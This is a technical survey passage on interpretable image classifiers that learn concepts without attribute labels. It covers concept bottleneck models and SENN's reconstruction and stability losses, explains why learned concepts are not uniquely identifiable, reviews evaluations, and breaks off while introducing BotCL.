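# Unsupervised Concept Discovery for Interpretable Image Classifiers

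## Image classifiers that decide through concepts

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as bird species or handwritten digits. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and they return an answer without a reason that a person could check. Concept-based classifiers are designed to give such a reason. They first estimate how strongly each of a small number of concepts is present in the picture, then choose the category from those estimates alone. A concept is a unit inside the classifier meant to stand for something a person can recognise in an image, such as a part, shape or colour. Early concept-based models learned their concepts from pictures that people had labelled attribute by attribute. In unsupervised concept discovery, the network learns its concepts without attribute labels, using only the images and,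 usually, their class labels (the category names).

### What a heat map leaves out

An ordinary classifier starts with a backbone, a network usually pretrained on a large image collection. The backbone turns the picture into a feature map, a coarse grid whose cells each hold a list of numbers describing what the network detected around that spot. The last layers condense these numbers, which have no names, into one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

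The usual explanation for such a network is a heat map laid over the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute one as follows. Think of the feature map as a stack of sheets $A^k$, one for each feature. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$, take the gradient of the score at every cell of a sheet (how much the score would move if that cell changed slightly) and average it over the sheet's $Z$ cells. This gives the sheet a weight. Then add up the sheets with their weights and set negative totals to zero, which is what the function ReLU does:

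$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The bright cells of $L^c$ mark the places that raised the score for class $c$. For two common networks of the time, the grid was only 14 by 14 cells. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that such a map easily locates the cat in a photograph but doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat".

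Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) found the same gap with bird photographs. For *Help Me Help the AI*, they interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds, and showed them a photograph of a marsh wren that the app had mistaken for a house wren. The researchers had no access to the app's network, so they mocked up several kinds of explanation for its answer. Many participants said of the heat maps, "It's just highlighting the bird." One asked about the highlighted regions, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Another participant, an experienced birder, did find the cause of the mistake in the wren's heat map, which did not highlight the white eyebrow that marsh wrens have and house wrens lack. But that participant already knew to look there.

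A concept explanation of the same photograph would name the eyebrow and give it a numerical coefficient. Participants mostly liked mock-ups of this kind because birders also identify birds feature by feature. But they complained that "white body" was too general to help a birder, and the coefficients meant little to some of them.

The arithmetic behind such an explanation is simple. The network computes a concept activation $t_\kappa$ for each concept $\kappa$, a number saying how strongly it finds that concept in the image. The layer holding these activations is a bottleneck if it is the only input to the final classifier. That classifier is often linear, meaning that the score of class $\omega$ is a weighted sum,

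$$s_\omega = \sum_\kappa w_{\omega\kappa}\, t_\kappa,$$

sometimes with a constant added for each class. The weight $w_{\omega\kappa}$ is the relevance score of the concept for the class, positive if the concept counts for it and negative if it counts against.

Suppose a model has just two concepts, "white eyebrow" and "brown back", with weights 2.0 and 0.5 for marsh wren and −1.5 and 1.0 for house wren. If the network gives the eyebrow an activation of 0.1 and the back 0.8, house wren wins by 0.65 to 0.60. Anyone who can see the white eyebrow in the photograph can trace the mistake to its low activation. Raising that activation to 0.9 makes marsh wren win by 2.2 to −0.55.

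### The supervised model and its price

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave this design its present name. Each training example has an image $x$, its class $y$, and a list $c$ of human labels for $k$ concepts. One network $g$ maps the image to the concepts and a smaller network $f$ maps the concepts to the class, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. To convert an existing classifier, a developer only has to resize one layer to $k$ units and add a loss that trains each unit to match the human label for its concept.

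The two networks can train separately, with $f$ learning from the human labels. Alternatively, $f$ can learn from the predictions of an already trained $g$, or both can train together on the joint loss

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{C}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big),$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong classes, $L_C$ penalises wrong concepts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On photographs of 200 bird species the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of test images, against 17.5% for the same network trained without concepts and about 24% for the other two schemes. Its predicted concepts were wrong about 3% of the time. So the bottleneck cost a few points of accuracy on birds. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, it cost nothing.

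In return, a radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can overwrite the activation for that concept and read off the new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this on the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

In the same experiments, Koh and colleagues also set $\lambda$ very low on the x-ray task, so that the class loss dominated. The concepts drifted away from the radiologists' meanings, and correcting them made the predictions slightly worse. A model that learns its concepts without annotations has $\lambda = 0$, so it needs something other than the concept loss to tie its concepts to meanings people recognize.

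Concept annotations, the human labels saying whether a concept is present in an image, are expensive. For *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 28 questions about each of 11,788 bird photographs. The answers fill in 312 yes-or-no attributes per photograph, about 3.7 million labels in all. A single worker with no special knowledge of birds labeled each photograph, and workers judged colors differently, with one calling a belly red and another calling it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced the individual answers with a majority vote for each species. If more than half the crows were labeled as having black wings, all crows received that label. They also dropped attributes that held for fewer than ten species, which left 112 of the 312.

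The species-level labels introduced their own errors, since a branch may hide a bird's legs in a given photograph, and males and females of one species can differ in plumage. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that these labels agree with the worker's answers for the individual photograph on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The audit also tested classifiers that received the per-photograph attributes but no image, and the best of them named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with about 80% for the jointly trained bottleneck. Some of the difference may come from visual detail that yes-or-no labels cannot record, and some is probably leakage, which is class information that a concept activation carries beyond the meaning of the concept. Paying for annotations therefore does not fully settle what a concept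 unit represents, and each new subject, such as mushrooms or skin lesions, requires paying for new ones.

### What "without annotations" means

"Unsupervised" here refers only to the concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) defines unsupervised concept learning as learning without any concept labels, while the task labels still act as weak supervision. For example, a training photograph is labeled as a marsh wren, but the bird's eyebrow is not labeled. A few methods also learn their concepts without class labels, though the final classifier still needs those labels.

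The discovered concepts have no names, so people have to work out what each one stands for, usually by looking at the images that activate it most. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, describe this as a bottom-up workflow, in which the model finds patterns first and people assign meanings later. Supervised models work top-down, starting with a fixed vocabulary of concepts and learning to detect them in the pixels.

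"Label-free" bottleneck models also run top-down. In the best-known version, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) summarises, a language model writes the list of concepts. The concept layer then learns to match scores from CLIP, a network that rates how well a piece of text fits an image. Although no person labels the images, every concept starts with a name and a machine-made label that is only as reliable as CLIP.

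### Built in, or added afterwards

Two of the Merlin users, both familiar with explanation methods, rightly asked whether the app recognised concepts first and then birds, or whether a separate program had produced the concept explanation afterwards.

After-the-fact methods look for concepts inside a trained classifier without changing it. For example, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) lists text attributes for a class, such as "yellow beak", and uses a segmentation model to cut out the matching image regions. It averages the classifier's internal activations over those regions and subtracts the average over regions showing other concepts. The difference is a direction inside the network that represents the concept. *ConEx* measures the concept's influence by blanking out the region and recording how far the class probability falls.

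This works on networks already in use and doesn't reduce accuracy, but the network may not have learned the concept. Koh and colleagues trained linear probes (small classifiers that read internal activations) to recover the bird attributes from an ordinary network. The probes were wrong on about 9% of labels, compared with 3% for the bottleneck model. Methods that discover concepts in a finished network can also be unstable. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that the same sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites features as a combination of a few active units from a large learned set) can extract very different concepts from the same data when only the random seed changes.

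When concepts are built into a classifier, it computes every class score from the concept activations, so a concept's contribution to a score is exactly its weight times its activation. This calculation is just as exact for a meaningless unit, so it doesn't show that a concept is meaningful. Some systems combine built-in concepts with post-hoc discovery by taking concepts from a trained classifier and building a new bottleneck on them.

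### Why class labels are not enough

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) sets three requirements for learned concepts: fidelity (they keep the information that matters in the image), diversity (they are few and distinct) and grounding (a person can understand them). Of these, training on class labels secures only part of fidelity, because the network needs to keep just enough information to tell the classes apart.

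Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. A model is given two handwritten digits and must classify whether their sum is odd. The natural concepts are the digits themselves, but a model that records only whether each digit is odd (1) or even (0) will also be right every time, and the class labels cannot distinguish the two solutions. If the training pairs never put an even digit before an odd one, the model can instead subtract the second parity from the first, which gives 1 for odd–even pairs and 0 for the other training pairs. It then scores perfectly in training but fails on every even–odd pair afterwards. Bortolotti and colleagues show that the number of such unintended solutions can be exponentially large.

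Sorting out what the units mean later does not always work. If the units are shuffled, so that the unit for 4 consistently fires on 8 and so on, people can relabel them. But *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes that relabelling cannot separate several digits that one unit has merged.

Eight on-or-off units have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own. A linear classifier could then identify every species correctly from its pattern, even if none of the units corresponded to a beak or a wing.

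### Two substitutes for concept labels

A reconstruction loss trains the model to rebuild its input from the concept activations $t$. A second network, the decoder $D$, receives only $t$ and outputs an image, and the loss is the squared difference between that image and the original, $\lVert D(t) - x\rVert^2$. Some methods rebuild the backbone's features instead of the pixels. The loss penalises the odd-or-even shortcut, because knowing only that a digit is odd is not enough to redraw a 7. It does not favour recognisable units, though, since a decoder may work just as well when each concept mixes several strokes as when each concept is a single stroke. It also suits handwritten digits better than natural photographs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* that a handwritten 7 almost always has its sharp corner at the top right, whereas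 the layout of a natural photograph is fairly arbitrary and cannot be stored in a short list of activations.

A contrastive loss pulls the concept vectors of matching images together and pushes those of other images apart. The designer decides what counts as a match, such as two photographs of the same species or two altered copies of one photograph. Two marsh wrens in different poses against different backgrounds both have an eyebrow stripe, so a concept that responds to the stripe lowers the loss, while one that responds to the reeds does not. Pushing other images apart keeps the model from giving every image the same activations. But when the matches come from class labels, as they do for Wang and colleagues, an arbitrary pattern that identifies the species satisfies the loss just as well as a set of real parts.

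Koh and colleagues ran an early test of such a substitute. They trained the self-explaining network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which includes a reconstruction loss, on the knee x-rays and gave it ten concepts, as many as the radiologists used. They then used linear probes to predict the radiologists' concepts from the learned ones. The error was 0.68, the same as for probes on an ordinary network, compared with 0.53 for the supervised bottleneck. By this measure, the learned concepts were no closer to the radiologists' concepts than an ordinary network's internal features were. The result comes from only two training runs on one task, and the learned concepts may have been sensible in ways the radiologists' list does not capture.

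### The datasets

Most of the experiments use three image collections. One is MNIST, which consists of small images of handwritten digits in ten classes. The digits are centred and simple, which makes them easier to reconstruct, and a reader can see at a glance whether a concept corresponds to a stroke.

CUB-200-2011, or CUB, is a bird dataset by Wah and colleagues with around 60 photographs for most species. Some species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers. The dataset includes the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph as well as the attributes. Unsupervised methods ignore these labels in training, but researchers can use them afterwards to check whether a supposed wing concept matches the position of a wing.

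ImageNet is much larger and more varied than CUB, and concept studies often use only some of its classes. Wang and colleagues used the first 200 for their main comparison. Backbones are also usually pretrained on ImageNet, which creates a small risk for the bird results. Caltech's CUB page warns that the test photographs may overlap with ImageNet's training images, so a pretrained backbone may already have been trained on some of the photographs used to test it.

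## SENN: concepts learned by reconstructing the image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed their three requirements for concepts (fidelity, diversity and grounding) and a classifier designed to meet them, the self-explaining neural network (SENN). SENN learns its concepts while it learns to classify, relying mainly on a reconstruction loss instead of concept annotations.

### From linear regression to concepts

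The starting point is linear regression, which predicts a number from measured inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$:

$$f(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give three reasons why people can read such a model. The inputs are things somebody observed. The sign and size of each coefficient $\theta_i$ show how its input affects the answer. The contributions add up, so a reader can look at each one separately. The researchers then make the model more powerful in steps while trying to keep these properties.

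First they let the coefficients depend on the input. A neural network takes $x$ and outputs the coefficients $\theta(x)$, so that $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x$ (they drop the constant). Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) point out in *Interpretability and Explainability* that statisticians have long used something similar, called varying-coefficient models. With no restriction on $\theta$, the model can compute nearly anything a deep network can, and it is just as hard to understand.

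The second change concerns the inputs. A single pixel means little to a person, so a concept encoder $h$ turns the image into a short list of $k$ concept activations, and the coefficients apply to those:

$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Here $\theta_i(x)$ is the relevance score of concept $i$. With ten classes, the relevance network outputs ten scores per concept, one for each class. The full definition also allows other ways of combining the products $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$, as long as the result never falls when one product rises and the products don't interact. The experiments always use a plain sum.

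SENN explains a prediction by listing the concept activations with their relevance scores. The list looks like the marsh wren example in the previous section, but the weights there were the same for every photograph. In SENN, a second network computes the weights $\theta$ from the image. The concept layer is therefore not a strict bottleneck, because information about the image can also reach the class scores through $\theta$.

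This second route has more capacity. For the colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the concept encoder has two convolutional layers, while the relevance network has five, followed by three fully connected layers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted most of the model's capacity to be in $\theta$. But if the encoder output 1 for every concept on every image, the relevance network could still classify perfectly by making its scores for each class add up to the right total, and the concepts would explain nothing. One reviewer objected that this part of the design "just moves the uninterpretability", in the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper.

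### The stability term

The defence against an unruly relevance network is a penalty that makes the model behave like a linear one in the neighbourhood of each image. The property wanted is that for every image $x_0$ there is some neighbourhood and some constant $L$ with

$$\lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\rVert \le L\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert$$

for all $x$ in that neighbourhood. In words, the relevance scores may change only about as fast as the concepts do. This is awkward to enforce directly, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola derive a substitute from the chain rule.

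Suppose for a moment that $\theta$ were constant. The score would then depend on the image only through the concepts $z = h(x)$, and the chain rule would give

$$\nabla_x f = \nabla_z f \cdot J_h(x),$$

where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of the encoder, a table showing how much each concept activation moves when each pixel changes slightly. Since $f = \theta^\top z$ is linear in $z$, its gradient $\nabla_z f$ is just $\theta$. So in a model with constant relevance scores, $\nabla_x f$ equals $\theta^\top J_h(x)$. In SENN the two can differ, and the penalty is the size of the difference:

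$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_h(x) \big\rVert$$

By the product rule, the full gradient of $\theta(x)^\top h(x)$ is $\theta^\top J_h + h^\top J_\theta$, where $J_\theta$ is the Jacobian of the relevance network. Subtracting the first term leaves a penalty of $\lVert h(x)^\top J_\theta(x)\rVert$, which is how fast the score changes because the relevance scores change. For the empty encoder that always outputs 1, $J_h$ is zero, so the penalty equals the norm of the score's entire gradient. This discourages that solution, at least if the penalty has enough weight.

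The term compares an image only with its near neighbours, so it doesn't directly limit how differently the network may weigh the same concept in two 7s that don't look alike. A concept that counts strongly for "7" in one image may therefore not do so in another. The NeurIPS reviewer also criticised this, and Marcinkevičs and Vogt class models of this family as interpretable only locally.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

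Nothing so far makes the concepts themselves meaningful. For fidelity, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a decoder $h_{dec}$, which makes $h$ the first half of an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it). With $\hat{x} = h_{dec}(h(x))$ as the rebuilt image, the whole system trains at once on

$$\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\theta(f) + \xi\,\mathcal{L}_h(x,\hat{x}),$$

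where $\mathcal{L}_y$ penalises wrong classes, $\mathcal{L}_h$ penalises bad reconstructions, and $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set the balance.

To make the concepts diverse, SENN also encourages sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts should be active in any one image. It is hard to establish how strongly sparsity was enforced, because the printed loss has no sparsity term. In the main text, $\xi$ multiplies the reconstruction error, but the appendix calls $\xi$ the "sparsity strength parameter" and sets it to 0.00002. Four graduate students who later rebuilt SENN from scratch took $\xi$ to cover both reconstruction and sparsity, according to a blog post by one of them, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. *C-SENN* (2022), which modifies the design, restates the original loss with one weight for reconstruction, another for stability and no sparsity term.

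After training, the researchers ground each concept by showing its prototypes, the few training images that activate it most. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* criticises this choice as arbitrary, because one could equally show the images that activate the concept least, and a reader might then interpret the concept differently.

The NeurIPS reviewer also doubted the autoencoder. They argued that to favour interpretable features, the reconstruction error would have to ignore noise and measure only whether those features survived, which would require knowing them in advance. An ordinary pixel error doesn't separate interpretable features from the rest of the image. On a bird photograph, it gives a large patch of reeds far more weight than the bird's thin white eyebrow.

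### One prediction, two explanations

There is a more basic problem, which a small calculation brings out. Take a SENN with two concepts. For some image the activations are $h = (0.9,\ 0.2)$ and the relevance scores for the predicted class are $\theta = (2,\ -1)$. The class score is

$$2 \times 0.9 - 1 \times 0.2 = 1.6,$$

so the first concept contributes 1.8 in favour of the class and the second 0.2 against it.

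Now build a second network out of the first. Choose any invertible matrix $M$, replace the activations $h$ by $Mh$ and the relevance scores $\theta$ by $M^{-\top}\theta$ (the inverse of $M$, transposed), and let the decoder multiply its input by $M^{-1}$ before doing anything else. The two matrices cancel wherever they meet:

- The class score is $(M^{-\top}\theta)^\top M h = \theta^\top M^{-1} M h = \theta^\top h$, as before.
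- The decoder receives $M^{-1}Mh = h$ and draws the same image.
- The Jacobian of the new encoder is $MJ_h$, so the stability term contains $\theta^\top M^{-1} M J_h = \theta^\top J_h$ and doesn't change either.

This holds for every image and every class. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The activations become $(1.1,\ 0.2)$ and the relevance scores $(2,\ -3)$. The score is still $2.2 - 0.6 = 1.6$, but the explanation changes. The second concept has the same activation but now counts against the class three times as heavily. The first concept is now the sum of the two old ones, so if those stood for a white eyebrow and a brown back, it stands for some blend of the two.

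Mixing also changes the prototypes. Suppose another image has activations $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ in the original network. On the first concept, it scores 0.6 and ranks below our image, which scores 0.9. After mixing, it scores 1.4 and ranks above our image, which scores 1.1, so a person inspecting the top images would see different pictures.

The second network is also no more complicated than the first. According to the appendix, the encoder and the relevance network both end in a fully connected layer, and a linear layer can absorb a matrix into its weights without getting larger. Training for classification, reconstruction and stability doesn't favor one network over the other.

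A sparsity penalty can break the tie. A common one sums the absolute activations, which gives 1.1 for the original network and 1.3 for the mixed one, so it favours the original. But this penalty is not dependable. Dividing all the activations by ten, multiplying the relevance scores by ten and adjusting the decoder to match cuts the penalty to a tenth and changes nothing else, unless something else in training limits the weights. The penalty can also reward the wrong grouping, because it favours few active concepts per image, which is only loosely related to favouring separate parts. If two parts always appear together with activations $(1,\ 1)$, a 45-degree rotation turns them into $(1.41,\ 0)$, and the total falls from 2 to 1.41. Such a penalty would merge the bar and the diagonal of a 7 into one unit if the two never occurred apart.

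What sparsity doesn't determine depends on the networks' architecture, their random starting weights and the course of training. These influences, called inductive biases, may well lead to recognisable strokes, but nothing in the loss guarantees it.

### The impossibility theorem

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this problem arises more generally when learning from images alone. In a "disentangled" representation, each unit follows one underlying factor, such as the width or slant of a stroke.

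The theorem assumes that images are generated from two or more independent factors $z$. There are then infinitely many one-to-one transformations of $z$ that preserve its probability distribution but make each transformed factor depend on every original factor almost everywhere. A decoder that first undoes such a transformation produces the same distribution of images from the transformed factors. A method given only the images therefore can't distinguish the two sets of factors. If it separates the factors in one set, it mixes those in the other.

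Suppose, for example, that stroke width and slant are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers, one proportional to width plus slant and the other to their difference. These are also independent and normally distributed with that spread, so no amount of unlabelled handwriting can show which pair is the real one.

Locatello and colleagues' theorem allows curved transformations as well as linear ones, but its learner gets no class labels. The matrix calculation for SENN covers only linear mixing and includes the labels, which don't help because the relevance scores absorb the change. Squires and Ravikumar describe the same ambiguity in concept extraction more generally: even if we assume the features are a linear function of the concepts, any invertible matrix remains possible until further assumptions rule it out.

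Labels narrow the possibilities somewhat. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, analyse an idealised classifier with fixed output weights and at least as many units as there are hidden variables that matter for the label. They prove that the best such network recovers those variables up to a linear mixture, so classification rules out nonlinear distortions but not linear mixing. To rule out linear mixing, they also require that the hidden variables be non-negative and follow a particular sparse distribution, that the number of units equal the number of variables, that activations be non-negative with a fixed variance within each class, and that training penalise large activations.

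In their simulations, every setup recovered the variables almost perfectly as a group, but individual units matched individual variables only when the data were sparse and the outputs were non-negative. These theorems don't apply directly to SENN, because its relevance scores vary from image to image, but they give an idea of how much one has to assume before expecting a single unit to represent a single thing.

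Other researchers have proposed assumptions that SENN's loss doesn't include. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), concepts can be identified if the classes differ enough in which concepts they involve, though this doesn't help with concepts unrelated to the class, such as the slant of someone's handwriting. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) requires each concept to change the image in a distinct way.

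Locatello and colleagues noted that the impossibility theorem concerns arbitrary data and leaves open what happens on real data. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets whose true factors were known. The models covered six methods, all autoencoders with an extra penalty meant to separate the factors. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a summary for practitioners, reports that the choice of training objective explained 37% of the variation. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without consulting the true factors. Reusing settings that had worked on another dataset beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time.

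SENN was not among the six methods, and its class labels give it some extra information. But training a SENN poses the same practical difficulty. Two runs may reach the same accuracy and reconstruction error with different concepts, and the training losses won't show which concepts are better.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and stability

SENN classified handwritten digits about as well as an ordinary network of its size. On MNIST's test images, it reached 99.11% accuracy without the stability term ($\lambda = 0$) and 98.7% with the strongest setting tried ($\lambda = 1$). The model that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used for their illustrations reached 99.03%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and deer, accuracy was 78.56%, which they describe as on par for models of that size. Other researchers have since tried the design on bird photographs and driving scenes.

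*Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a student reimplementation, reports accuracy on MNIST similar to the original paper's. It also reports that accuracy fell as $\lambda$ increased, by considerably more than in the original paper. It notes that MNIST is too easy to show that SENN performs as well as the best ordinary networks.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola devised two numerical tests of the explanations. The first, faithfulness, measures whether the concepts with high relevance scores matter to the prediction. They set one concept's relevance score to zero, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class dropped, and repeated this for each concept. Faithfulness is the correlation between these drops and the relevance scores. They compared SENN with LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining trained models, on small tables of non-image data, where SENN used the raw inputs as its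 concepts. They then ran the test on MNIST with learned concepts, and they report an advantage for SENN.

The test is cleaner for SENN than for an ordinary image classifier, where a researcher has to paint over pixels to "remove" something. It is also rather easy to pass. Deleting concept $i$ lowers the class score by exactly $\theta_i h_i$, by construction, so the correlation largely compares $\theta_i$ with $\theta_i h_i$. The correlation will be high whenever the activations are positive and of similar size, regardless of what the concepts represent. A concept with a negative activation and a positive relevance score counts against the class, so *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* recommends reading the product rather than the relevance score alone.

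The second test measures stability. For a given image, a search looks for a nearby image that maximises

$$\frac{\lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x')\rVert}{\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert},$$

the change in the explanation relative to the change in the concepts. For methods that explain pixels, the denominator is the change in the pixels. SENN did much better than all the others. On a poster, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give the figures for a single handwritten 7: 0.01 for SENN, between 0.91 and 1.66 for five methods that explain by pixels, and 6.23 for LIME.

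Such a wide gap probably reflects a real difference, since the paper also shows that faint noise visibly changed the other methods' heat maps while the predicted probability moved by no more than 0.0001. The exact figures are less meaningful because SENN's ratio has concepts in the denominator while the other methods' ratios have pixels, so the scales differ. SENN's ratio also depends on arbitrary units. Multiplying the activations by ten and dividing the relevance scores by ten changes no prediction but makes the ratio a hundred times smaller.

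The test also examines only half of the explanation, tracking $\theta$ but not $h$. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked $h$ in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST and found small changes to a picture of a 9, at most 0.3 per pixel, that pushed its concept activations towards those of a 2 without changing the predicted class. Across the test set, an altered digit's concept activations were often closer to those of a digit from another class than an unaltered digit's are to those of its nearest neighbour in its own class.

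The relevance scores hardly changed during the attack, which surprised Zheng and colleagues, who had expected the relevance network to respond as if it had received a 2. If the concepts resemble those of a 2 but the relevance scores and the answer are still those of a 9, then, given the architecture, the relevance network is probably doing much of the classifying, and the concepts constrain it less than the explanation implies.

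### What the concepts turned out to be

In their main MNIST example, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used only five concepts so that the network would have to sort digits into broad types. Based on its prototypes, they link the third concept to diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in 7s. This concept strongly supported the predicted class for both digits they show. The fourth concept's prototypes were largely "stylized 2's", and it counted against one of the two predictions.

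Ideally, a concept is a part that several digits can share, such as a diagonal stroke. "Stylized 2's" is closer to a class, or a subset of one. A reader who is told that an image is not a 7 because it resembles a stylized 2 learns little about which marks made the difference.

The interpretations also depend on the viewer. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* describes the third concept as a horizontal dash and a diagonal stroke, and says such explanations "require some imagination". In the students' own runs, explanations that made sense were hard to find and not typical of the rest. They partly blame the sparsity penalty, which still allows one unit to combine, for example, thickness and roundness. Concepts still overlapped in DiSENN, a variant they built with a different autoencoder.

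On CIFAR-10, the concepts corresponded to dominant colours and simple patterns such as stripes. They helped to explain one mistake, in which SENN labelled a deer as a ship. The explanation suggested that a blue background had counted against "deer". That is useful for debugging the classifier, but the concept is a background colour, and a heat map might have highlighted the same area.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) checked this more systematically in *Concept Activation Regions*. They trained a SENN with five concepts on MNIST, following the original procedure, and compared it with four concepts that people use for digits: loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. For each test image, they calculated how much closer its internal representation was to images with a given human concept than to images without it. They then correlated this closeness with the relevance score of each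 SENN concept. The strongest positive correlation for each was as follows.

| SENN concept | Closest human concept | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | horizontal line | 0.26 |
| 2 | vertical line | 0.71 |
| 3 | horizontal line | 0.71 |
| 4 | vertical line | 0.02 |
| 5 | loop | 0.57 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that three of the five concepts match human ones and that their list of human concepts doesn't cover the other two. This is the best evidence that SENN can find strokes without anyone naming them. The correlation of 0.71 is well above what one would expect from arbitrary units.

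The human labels in this check, however, were based on the digit class, not the individual picture. Every 1, 4 and 7 counts as having a vertical line, and every other digit counts as curved. A unit that only recognised the group "1, 4 or 7" would therefore correlate with "vertical line" and show an equally strong negative correlation with "curvature". Concept 2 has this pattern, with correlations of 0.71 for vertical line and −0.69 for curvature. It may respond to upright strokes or to the digits 1, 4 and 7, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The check also used relevance scores, which come from the second network, rather than concept activations.

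Bortolotti and colleagues tested SENN on pairs of digits, where the right concepts are the digits themselves. When SENN had to give the sum of the two digits, it scored 0.97 for its answers and 0.80 for its concepts, after the researchers matched each unit to the digit it fitted best (both scores run from 0 to 1). When it only had to say whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.99 for its answers and 0.49 for its concepts. A plain concept bottleneck, trained without concept labels and without a decoder, scored higher than SENN for its concepts in the first task (0.99) but far lower in the second (0.09).

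In the odd-or-even task, the plain bottleneck merged many digits into the same concept, while SENN merged almost none. Bortolotti and colleagues found that adding a reconstruction loss to the plain bottleneck did not improve its concepts, although one would expect reconstruction to help keep digits separate. They suspect that SENN kept the digits apart because its relevance network is flexible enough to solve the task without merging them. Koh and colleagues' poor result for SENN on knee x-rays also casts some doubt on the benefit of reconstruction. Neither group reports training SENN without its decoder, which would directly test what reconstruction contributes.

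## BotCL: concepts located by attention and trained by comparing images

In SENN, information about the image reaches the class scores through both the concepts and the relevance network, which makes it hard to tell how much the concepts contribute. In the Bottleneck Concept Learner (BotCL), which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, the classifier receives only the concept activations and uses the same weights for every image. BotCL also produces an attention map for each concept, showing where in the image the model found it. Wang and colleagues trained one version with a reconstruction loss and another with a contrastive loss, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two losses.

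### From photograph to class score

The input in this example is a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, one of the species in CUB, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. The backbone, a pretrained 18-layer network called ResNet-18, turns it into a feature map $F$ of 7 by 7 cells with 512 numbers in each. An extra layer reduces these to 128 per cell. BotCL then adds a position embedding $P$, a set of numbers that differs from cell to cell, so that the features carry some information about their position in the image.

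The model also holds one learned vector $c_\kappa$ for each concept $\kappa$, 50 of them for photographs and 20 for digits. Wang and colleagues call these vectors concept prototypes, though they are lists of numbers and not example images like SENN's prototypes. Two small networks, $Q$ and $K$, transform the concept vector and the features of each cell so that a dot product can compare them. A function $\phi$ then squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1:

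$$a_\kappa = \phi\big(Q(c_\kappa)^\top K(F+P)\big)$$

This gives 49 attention values per concept, one for each cell. If the concept is absent, all of them should be close to 0.

*Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* defines $\phi$ differently for photographs and digits. For photographs, $\phi$ is the sigmoid, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, applied to each value separately, so several concepts, such as a colour and a body part, can occupy the same cell. Two strokes are less likely to share a place, so for digits BotCL multiplies the sigmoid by a softmax across the concepts, which reduces a concept's value in a cell when other concepts score higher there.

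To get the concept activation, BotCL adds up the attention over all the cells and applies the hyperbolic tangent, which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and levels off at 1:

$$t_\kappa = \tanh\Big(\sum_m a_{\kappa m}\Big)$$

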